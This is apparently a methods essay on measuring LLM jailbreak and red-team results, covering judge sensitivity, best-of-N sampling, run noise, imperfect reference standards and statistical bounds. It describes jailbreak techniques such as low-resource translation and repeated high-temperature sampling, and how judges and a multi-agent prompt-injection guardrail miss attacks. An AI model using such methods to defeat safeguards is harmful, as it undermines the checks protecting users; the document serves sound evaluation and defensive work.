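The judge can change a ranking even when the attacks and responses stay fixed. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only judge model, then labelled every response under 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or an overall verdict, and either told the judge that it was an expert or did not. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

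DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses was 13.3% with one set of instructions and 37.5% with another. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing changed its rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. Across the six models, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 points.

The ranking changed much less. The mean tau between the rankings from two sets of instructions was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96), or fewer than one reversed pair in 15 on average. Under all 12 sets, DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

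The middle of the ranking was less stable. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and checked whether any two sets of instructions put a pair of models in different orders. This happened in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For eight of the 15 pairs, it happened in at most 1%. These percentages overstate the disagreement, because a resample counts even if only one of the 12 sets of instructions gives a different order. In the original data, GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine sets, a lower rate under two and the same rate under one. All three exceptions came from instructions that asked for an overall verdict.

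The ranking is also slightly less stable at the safe end than at the unsafe end. MiniMax M2's rate was never higher than GPT-4.1's in the original data, but the two were only a few points apart, and their order changed in about half of the resamples.

Much of the movement came from the 100 requests about copyright, where the measured rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions. In every other category it varied by less than 6 points. A close paraphrase of a protected text can defensibly be judged harmful or harmless, and the wording of the instructions probably determined which judgment was made.

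Zhang also ran a version with three judge models, and the mean tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the models, because each received different instructions. GLM-5, which gave the highest rates, received only the wordings that had also produced the highest rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without human labels, we can't tell from either version which judge was right.

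### Judges of different kinds

Larger reversals appear when the judges work differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used three judges to assess eight kinds of attack on three older models, with 50 requests for each combination. The table gives the ASR for one of the attacks, an automated one that refines its prompts over several rounds.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
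| Search for refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with written scoring rules | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 appears the most vulnerable of the three models under the classifier and the least vulnerable under the language model. The attack produced several candidate responses for each request, and not all the judging procedures chose among them in the same way, so the table compares whole procedures, not just final verdicts. A published ASR also reflects the whole procedure used to produce it.

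The ranking of the attacks changed just as sharply. Attacks that used translation into less common languages ranked first of eight under the phrase search, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the language model, with 2.7%. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal.

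Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, looked for this problem in Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs many attacks on a model and reports an ASR for each category of attack. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators follow fixed rules, such as searching for a phrase. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had a language model also label the resulting responses, about 23,000 in total. Its labels differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

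They then used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a checker. It agreed with the language-model judge on 89% of responses in the 22 categories and with Garak's own evaluators on 72%. In the category where the two differed most, the checker agreed with Garak's evaluator on only 2% of responses, so a user of the default settings would have seen nearly the opposite result. The rule-based evaluators were not always worse, however. They did better in four of the 22 categories. (One of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the checker on 93%.)

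Erez and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluator can move a reported attack success rate by up to 33 points in either direction. This is closer to an upper limit than to a typical error, because they based each range on how often the judge and the checker disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate.

The study did not test whether the three models changed rank. The ranges were about equally wide for all three, which suggests that the type of attack mattered more than the model. If the errors also went in the same direction for every model, the ranking could still be correct even though each attack success rate was badly wrong. A developer has to check whether the errors go in the same direction.

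### One try against many

The number of tries can change an attack success rate more than either the attack or the judge does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one, both on a version of Llama 2. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each prompt and kept the best, while the established one produced a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success on a prompt, at least one of 392 tries is almost certain to succeed, so a reader can't tell from these figures which attack is better.

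Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the repetition contributed. They took the same 100 harmful prompts, varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, mainly the temperature, and collected 49 responses per prompt at each setting. The success rate on a single try stayed around 20% at nearly every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Many prompts almost never succeeded at low temperatures. At higher ones, more of these had a small chance of success, while other prompts became less likely to succeed, so the average hardly moved.

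They also tested how often repeated sampling succeeds without an attack. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 unaltered prompts from Chu and colleagues' evaluation, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In the original evaluation, the rate for one try without an attack was 31%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with a similar judge, and most of the others were below 60%. Many of the 160 prompts were not clearly harmful, and 2.0 is a very high temperature, so 83% is a poor estimate of how unsafe the model is. But the result shows that a sophisticated attack scored on its best try needs to be compared with plain repetition.

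*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar result at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. All three judges found that Llama 2 refused all 50 unaltered requests on the first try. After 100 tries per request, the phrase search counted all 50 requests as successes, and the language-model judge counted half. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and false alarms add up over 100 tries, so the true success rate may be below half.

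More tries can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose 10% of harmful prompts always succeed against model A and the rest never do. Against model B, every prompt has an independent 2% chance of success on each try.

| Tries per prompt | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | 98% |

On one try, B looks five times safer. From six tries onwards, A looks safer, and at 50 tries it looks much safer. The figures for B come from 1 − 0.98^*K*, where *K* is the number of tries. A's figure stays the same because repeating a prompt that never succeeds makes no difference.

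Both rankings are valid. B gives fewer harmful answers if people mostly ask a harmful question once and leave, but if someone is willing to ask 50 times, A gives harmful answers to fewer prompts. A one-try proxy could match only the first ranking.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out the general case. Each prompt has its own chance of success, and the way these chances are spread out determines how fast the ASR grows. The researchers describe the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, here called *a* and *b*. A small *a* means that a lot of prompts have a chance close to zero. If a team has measured the ASR after *n* tries, then for a larger number *K*

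ASR after *K* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* tries) × (*n*/*K*)^*a*

If two models both have an ASR of 40% after 100 tries, but *a* is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the formula predicts ASRs of 76% and 52% after 1,000 tries. The models look equally safe at 100 tries, but the first is much more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

With 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that altered prompts at random was less successful than a rival on one try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. Their formula predicts that every model eventually reaches 100%, which is false for model A in the example. If some prompts never succeed, the formula will overestimate the ASR at very large numbers of tries.

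### Running the same test again

A second run can give a different result even when the attack, the judge and the number of tries are fixed. Many automated attackers and judges add their own randomness to the model's. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that answers flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. It also found that a single try misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

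Whether this affects a ranking depends on how many cases the test averages over. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three repeats of the same test on three models under two conditions. The standard deviation of the ASR between runs ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. If that average held for two models, the difference between their single-run results would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. This is a rough guide because there were only three runs. The repeats used a small part of the benchmark, and a full run of 320 tasks per model should vary less.

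The same table shows a change in ranking that has little to do with noise. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 tied at an ASR of 13.3% in one condition, but in the other GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 33.3% and GLM-5 had 11.1%.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) examined the judge's randomness using four kinds of attack on five models. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 points when an attack counted as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. With the judge's temperature at 0, the judge gave the same verdict each time, so this rule made no difference. At 1.0, the ASR under the rule was 15 to 54 points lower than at 0. Changing the random seed moved most results by up to 20 points.

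The order of the attacks nevertheless stayed the same through these changes, which is evidence against expecting reversals everywhere. However, Monteuuis and colleagues compared attacks rather than models, and the seed comparison used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the ASR by ten percentage points.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for agents, also reports that the overall ASR changed little when the same 60 cases were run three times. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But the categories averaged only two cases each, so these runs can't support a ranking within a category.

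### A crossed design

A developer can measure all of these effects together by testing every combination of model, attack, judge and repeat. With five models, three attacks, four repeats and 200 harmful goals, the red team needs 12,000 attempts. Extra judges require no new attempts, because they can label the saved responses. Four judge configurations would produce 48,000 labels.

1. **Fix what should not vary.** The team writes down the definition of harm, the goals and the number of tries that count before it runs anything.
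2. **Choose attacks that differ in ways open to a real attacker.** They should include different routes into the system as well as different wordings. If full testing on every route costs too much, a short trial can find each model's weaker one. Sakib and colleagues found that five paired attempts per model and setting recovered about 73% of the risk that testing tool outputs alone had missed.
3. **Give every judge the same saved responses.** The judge configurations should include at least two judge models and two wordings, with every model receiving every wording. This avoids the confusion in Zhang's comparison of three judge models.
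4. **Repeat each run.** *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses four runs and compares the model rankings from all six pairs of runs. It also calculates the ASR for one, two, three and four tries from the same data. A case that fails in one of the four runs counts as 25% at one try, 50% at two, 75% at three and 100% at four. A reversal like the one between models A and B may therefore begin to show without any further testing.
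5. **Count the reversals.** Three attacks, four judge configurations and four repeats give 48 rankings. For each pair of models, the team counts how many of the 48 put the same model ahead.

The team should look at where the reversals occur as well as how many there are. Reversals between repeats with the same attack and judge measure noise, and more goals or more runs will reduce them. If reversals are much more common between attacks than between repeats, the models really do have different weaknesses, and more runs won't make them go away. In this invented example, two pairs have the same count but need different reports:

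| Pair | Rankings that agree | Where the others occur | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 47 of 48 | A single run | P is safer than Q in these tests |
| P and R | 32 of 48 | Scattered over attacks, judges and repeats | No order |
| Q and R | 32 of 48 | All 16 under one attack | Q is safer under two attacks, R under the third |

Each set of responses produces four of the 48 rankings, so the rankings are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty, the team can resample the 200 goals many times, keeping all the results for a goal together, and recount the reversals each time. Researchers can also use the same data to estimate how much of the variation comes from the target, the auditor and the judge.

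The team then has to decide how many reversals are too many. It might publish an order only for pairs of models that fall in the same order in at least 90% of the rankings, provided that it picks this threshold before seeing the results. Under that rule, Zhang's 12 sets of instructions would support putting DeepSeek V3 last for safety, but not ordering GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell in the same order in only nine of the 12. A developer checking a proxy against that ranking should leave such a pair out of the score, because the reference doesn't reliably show which model is safer.

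## What a red team's misses do to the evaluator's measured accuracy

Repeating a red-team exercise shows how much its results vary, but not what it misses every time. A team that never tries a certain kind of attack will overlook the same weaknesses on every run, even if it ranks the models consistently. Those misses distort the evaluator's measured accuracy, because a developer who validates against the red team counts anything the team missed as safe.

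### Eighty vulnerabilities counted as safe

Take an invented example in which a developer tests 1,000 pairs of a model and a harmful behaviour, 200 of them truly vulnerable. The red team has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, so it finds 120 of the vulnerable pairs, misses 80 and raises 8 false alarms. The proxy has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, so it finds 150 and raises 40 false alarms. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

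| Result | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the pair | 90 | 0.4 | 90.4 |
| Only the proxy flags it | 60 | 39.6 | 99.6 |
| Only the red team flags it | 30 | 7.6 | 37.6 |
| Neither flags it | 20 | 752.4 | 772.4 |

The developer sees only the last column. Scored against the red team, the proxy has a sensitivity of 90.4 out of 128, or 70.6%, and a specificity of 772.4 out of 872, or 88.6%. Both figures are too low. Of the 99.6 flags counted as false alarms, 60 are real vulnerabilities that the red team missed. The proxy's measured precision is 48%, but 79% of the pairs it flags are actually vulnerable.

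The red team's two kinds of error affect different figures. Its misses put vulnerable pairs among the supposedly safe ones, which lowers the proxy's measured specificity. Its false alarms put safe pairs among the supposedly vulnerable ones, which lowers measured sensitivity. With independent errors,

measured sensitivity = *a* × sensitivity + (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity)

measured specificity = *b* × specificity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − sensitivity)

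where *a* is the share of the red team's positives that are truly vulnerable (120 of 128) and *b* is the share of its negatives that are truly safe (792 of 872). The sensitivity and specificity on the right are the proxy's true ones. Each measured figure is an average of the true figure and a smaller one, as long as the proxy is better than chance. Independent errors in the reference can therefore make a useful evaluator look worse, but never better. The melioidosis test that Lim and colleagues re-examined lost its good name in this way.

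### The same proxy with shared weaknesses

Now suppose the proxy tends to find what the red team finds. It catches 110 of the 120 vulnerable pairs that the red team caught, but only 40 of the 80 that the red team missed. It also shares 4 of the red team's 8 false alarms. The proxy still finds 150 vulnerable pairs and raises 40 false alarms, so its true accuracy hasn't changed.

| Result | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
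|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the pair | 110 | 4 | 114 |
| Only the proxy flags it | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Only the red team flags it | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Neither flags it | 40 | 756 | 796 |

Measured sensitivity rises from 70.6% to 89.1%, 14 points above the true value. Measured specificity rises to 91.3%, still below the true 95%, because 40 of the apparent false alarms are real vulnerabilities.

A proxy with a sensitivity of 95%, no false alarms and errors independent of the red team's would produce the same four totals (114, 76, 14 and 796), so a developer can't tell from this table whether a proxy is excellent or is mediocre and shares the red team's weaknesses. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), a paper on how strict a test for releasing a model should be, makes the related point that the correlation between tests' errors has to be estimated from cases whose true status someone has labelled,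 so public leaderboard scores won't reveal it.

Scoring proxies against the red team also penalises those that would add the most to it. If the red team misses 80 of the 200 vulnerable pairs, the most useful proxy to run alongside it is one that finds all 80. If that proxy had a true sensitivity of 75%, it would also find 70 of the other 120. Together, the two tests would catch every vulnerable pair. But the proxy's measured sensitivity would be at most about 61%, and only 55% if it shared none of the red team's false alarms. The proxy that shares the red team's weaknesses scores 89.1%, although the two together catch only 160 of the 200 pairs.

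This matters most when a developer is choosing between proxies. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference often did only limited damage to the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests. The damage was severe when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. In the running example, a proxy that caught 105 of the red team's 120 finds and 15 of its 80 misses would have a true sensitivity of only 60%. If it also shared 4 false alarms with the red team, its measured sensitivity would be 85%, well above that of the independent proxy, whose true sensitivity is 75%.

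*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a very similar example for typhoid, in which 20% of patients are infected and the reference, blood culture, finds half of them with no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% would have a measured sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 82.2% if the two tests' errors were independent. If their errors were moderately correlated among infected patients, the measured values would be 96% and 84%. Measured sensitivity is correct in the independent case because the reference has no false positives to lower it.

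### How far the rule holds

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives the usual rule that independent errors in the reference tend to make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. In one of Foody's examples, the classifier is right half the time and the reference is right 70% of the time. If the classifier is also wrong wherever the reference is wrong, the two agree on 80% of cases.

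Shared errors can also lower the score. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* that the direction of the bias depends on prevalence, the accuracy of the test and how strongly the errors are correlated. When test and reference both had a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and moderately correlated errors, measured sensitivity was too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, while the reverse was true of measured specificity.

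The running example behaves the same way. The table below varies the proportion of vulnerable pairs and keeps everything else fixed, including the degree of sharing and the proxy's true sensitivity (75%) and specificity (95%).

| Vulnerable pairs | Independent errors: sensitivity, specificity | Shared errors: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43.5%, 94.4% | 72.9%, 95.1% |
| 20% | 70.6%, 88.6% | 89.1%, 91.3% |
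| 60% | 74.2%, 68.6% | 91.2%, 78.3% |

At 2%, nearly half of the red team's positives are false alarms, and the proxy correctly passes most of them. A developer whose models become safer over time could therefore see a proxy's measured sensitivity fall from 71% to 44% and conclude that the proxy had become outdated, even though neither test had changed. Having a person read every apparent red-team success would prevent most of this drop by removing the false alarms.

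### Where shared errors come from

The proxy and the red team make some of the same errors when they use the same judge or prompts. If one judge labels the responses for both, both tests miss any harmful answer that the judge wrongly passes. If a developer builds the proxy's prompt list from past red-team successes, the proxy also misses the kinds of attack that the red team missed. Using a different judge for each test helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that judges from different model families may still share some.

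Shared training data has the same effect. *False Confidence* (2026) reports a test of a model that outlines the neck bones in medical images. Its outlines scored 0.897 out of 1 for overlap with outlines drawn by experts, but 0.973 for overlap with those of a second model trained partly on the same expert examples. A developer who trains a judge on a language model's labels and then validates it against the same model should expect a similar increase in the judge's score.

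Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI software that detects inflammation around the root of a tooth. Of these, 33 compared the software with a person's reading of the same image, and in one more they couldn't establish the reference. Software and reader will both miss a lesion that the image doesn't show. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against a separate three-dimensional scan. The two evaluations also differed in size and patients, so the reference may explain only part of the gap. Hiding the software's output from the reader wouldn't prevent these shared misses, because they come from the image.

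Measured accuracy can be inflated when the label and the evaluator both depend on wording. DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents, tries to stop hostile instructions spreading from one agent to the next by flagging replies that closely resemble the text the agent has read. In its original test data, a reply counted as infected if it contained a fixed phrase. Against that label, DonkeyRail's AUC, the chance that it scores a random infected reply above a random clean one, was 0.998. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) instead checked whether a reply made two later agents carry out the planted instruction, a harmless sum, and found an AUC of 0.72 on 72 attacks. At its default setting, the guardrail missed 8 of the 19 replies that spread the instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, mostly where the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template.

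The old and new tests used different data, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the labels. Xiao also proves, more generally, that an evaluator can have a perfect AUC against a substitute label and any AUC from 0 to 1 against the behaviour the label is supposed to represent. Only cases with both the substitute label and a label for the behaviour itself can show how much the two differ.

### When the evaluator helps to make its own reference

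Incorporation bias arises when the reference standard includes the result of the test being evaluated. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity, and that it often occurs when the reference is a clinician's judgement, because the clinician may have used the test to reach that judgement.

In the running example, a developer worried about the red team's misses might call a pair vulnerable if either the red team or the proxy flags it. Every pair the proxy flags then counts as vulnerable, so the proxy can't raise a false alarm and its measured specificity is 100%. With independent errors, its measured sensitivity is 190 out of 227.6, or 83.5%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that leaving the test under evaluation out of the combined reference avoids the problem.

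The evaluator can also influence the reference less directly. A red team that knows which pairs the proxy flagged may search those harder, and so find more in them than in equally vulnerable pairs that the proxy passed. Radiologists call this diagnostic review bias. To avoid it, the developer should hide the proxy's results from the red team and decide in advance how much effort to spend on each pair.

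Even careful rechecking causes a related problem if it covers only the disagreements between the evaluator and the human labels, because any mistakes they share remain in the reference. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its automated evaluator disagreed with human labels on 84 responses, which reviewers then relabelled without seeing either verdict. They reversed 18 of the human labels: 2 of the evaluator's 10 apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks, and 16 of its 74 apparent misses were not jailbreaks. This is strong evidence that the first labels contained errors, but nobody rechecked the responses on which the evaluator and the first label agreed.

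Suppose that, in the running example, experts recheck every pair on which the proxy and the red team disagree, and never make a mistake. With independent errors, the proxy's measured specificity becomes 95.2%, almost exactly right. Its measured sensitivity becomes 83.4%, over eight points too high, because the 20 vulnerable pairs that both tests missed still count as safe. With shared weaknesses, there are 40 such pairs, and measured sensitivity reaches 93.9%. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that it is generally not recommended because it biases the results. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would give the developer a chance to find the shared misses.

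### When the red team finds nothing

The red team found nothing in 872 of the 1,000 pairs, but 80 of those 872 are vulnerable. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a pair is vulnerable from 20% to 9.2%.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change one's mind. For a negative result it is

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity

which for this red team is 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.40. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it: odds of 1 to 4 become about 1 to 10. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.01, or 60, and raises the chance from 20% to 94%.

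The likelihood ratio of a clean result depends heavily on the red team's sensitivity, which developers rarely know. A clean result would leave a 2.5% chance that the pair was vulnerable if sensitivity were 90%, and a 15% chance if it were 30%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring sensitivity with a positive control, a model that the developer knows can produce the harmful behaviour. A team that finds the behaviour in 12 of 20 such models has an estimated sensitivity of 60%. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models of this kind but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The estimate will be too high if planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones, or if the real target behaves better when it detects a test.

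In the running example, a second clean result from an independent team would reduce the chance from 9.2% to about 4%. If the second team had the same blind spots as the first, its result would not reduce the chance at all.

Developers more often report a clean result as zero successes in *n* tries. The upper bound on the success rate is then exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* as before. For 520 tries, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

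Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for those effects. In a red-team exercise, thoroughness depends partly on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only 60% of harmful responses, zero flagged responses out of 520 means the true rate could be as high as about 0.96%. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that applying the rule to a side effect nobody has observed can make it seem more common than it is.

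### Why clustered prompts weaken the bound

The bound assumes that the tries are independent. Authors of prompt sets often write a few templates and vary the details, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The later refusals then add little information. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. (Kaur treats this division as an approximation and recommends a model of the clusters for a formal bound.) If every prompt in a cluster always gave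 the same result, the 520 prompts would amount to about 21 independent tries, and the bound would be around 13%.

An expert who adapts each attempt to the last response makes the attempts even more dependent on one another. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. Five independent campaigns without a success therefore give an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds. The bound is high because it applies to a determined expert's whole effort rather than to one prompt from a list.

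### The evidential ceiling

Kaur combines these ideas in what the paper calls an evidential ceiling: the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses on a given budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the hypotheses are usually a harm rate *p* and an acceptable rate half as large. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

With 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if *p* is 1%, but only by a factor of 1.3 if *p* is 0.1%, because a rarer harm is more likely to be absent anyway. The table gives the number of independent prompts needed for a model with harm rate *p* to produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, and the number needed for a clean result to shift the odds a hundredfold.

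| Harm rate *p* | Clean result less than 5% of the time | Hundredfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the largest affordable list has 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds that the model is safe from harms rarer than about 0.0014%. For such harms, Kaur would look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

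Skilled red teaming can do much better, because each campaign may separate the hypotheses more sharply than a single prompt does. A campaign's value depends on how often it succeeds against unsafe models compared with acceptable ones. A team that breaks 90% of both learns nothing from a failure. In the running example, the same regulator would need four campaigns without a successful attack on a pair to bring the odds of vulnerability from 1 in 4 to below 1 in 100, assuming the campaigns' misses were independent.

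This arithmetic is sound, but one of Kaur's headline findings is easy to misread. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, so this does not show that good behaviour can outweigh a proven failure. A single failure favours the safer hypothesis because it is fewer than either rate predicts: about five for the higher rate and two or three for the lower. For a list of this size, a single failure favours the higher rate but carries less weight than a clean result only when the harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison also concerns how often a model misbehaves. If the question is whether it can produce a dangerous behaviour at all, one verified instance settles it, as Kaur acknowledges.

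Kaur then applies the framework to eight published evaluation suites. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is half that, none of the suites has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chances range from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. It takes only 299 prompts to certify that a single model's harm rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight suites have more than that. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, without a single failure 59% of the time.

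The audit uses only one fact about each suite, its size, and the harm rates are assumptions. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures how often a model produces harmful answers. Kaur states these limits and doesn't present the results as a ranking of quality.

The audit's reassuring findings also depend on the prompts being independent. AdvBench easily meets the 299-prompt standard if all 520 of its prompts count fully. With ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, however, they are worth only about 274 independent prompts, and AdvBench falls short. These values are illustrative, not measured from AdvBench, but they show that a little clustering can change the result. The pessimistic findings are safer, since clustering only makes it harder to rule out rare harms.

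A red-team exercise that finds no failures also leaves the evaluator's sensitivity unmeasured, because there are no known failures for it to catch. Xiao ran the agent experiment on a second model, and none of the 72 attacks on it spread the instruction. The guardrail's sensitivity was therefore undefined, but it flagged 98 of that model's 192 legitimate replies.

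## Building a better reference from human labels and several tests

A developer can improve on an automated judge's verdicts by having people label the responses. Labeling is slow, so the developer has to choose which responses to label, and that choice determines which of the evaluator's errors can be found. If no single reference is good enough, the developer also needs a rule for combining several.

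### An audit of flagged responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in the ICML paper *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels. They tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B, and a small and a large version of Gemma. They used five kinds of attack. One repeated the plain request, two searched automatically for effective wording, one altered the request at random up to 10,000 times, and one had a second language model rewrite it.

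A judge called StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only the responses it had flagged. They rated each from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses, and labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. The researchers rechecked 90 labels and agreed with 95% of them.

Only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about the other 5,205 (78%). The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round. The labelling rule could count willing compliance as harmful even when the instructions wouldn't have worked, so a stricter rule would have counted fewer attacks as successful.

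Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on the same responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, which left 2,746 responses and meant that guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% (the paper gives 53% elsewhere), little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama's answers to plain requests and 58% on the larger Gemma model's.

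Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" wouldn't have made the judges reliable. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is chance. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

### What flagged responses can show

These labels measure StrongREJECT's precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody checked the responses it passed for harmful ones. For the other four judges, the labels show only how well each one classifies responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

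Judging only the responses that another judge has flagged is much harder than judging everything a model writes. In an invented example, an attack produces 10,000 responses and one judge flags 600, of which 130 are harmful. The other 9,400 are all harmless refusals. A second judge correctly passes the 9,400 and decides each of the 600 by coin toss. Its accuracy on a balanced sample of the flagged responses is 50%. Over all 10,000, its specificity is 97.6%, but its precision is only 22%, so most of the "successful attacks" it reports would be false.

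The audit is therefore good evidence that judges report many false successes under attack, but it doesn't show that they perform at about chance level on ordinary traffic or on red-team transcripts as a whole. Schwinn and colleagues left out the unflagged responses because most are refusals and reading them would have used up the labelling budget. This is a fair reason not to label them all, but a small random sample would have given at least a rough idea of what StrongREJECT missed.

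The researchers also offer a shorter benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled best, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. Some of the gain probably comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to score them. The shorter list also changes which harms the benchmark represents. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is.

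### Multiplying the attack success rate by precision

Schwinn and colleagues used their labels to correct the attack success rate (ASR), multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack that altered requests at random had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The attacks' ranking can change only if precision differs between them, so a developer can't apply one correction factor to all of them.

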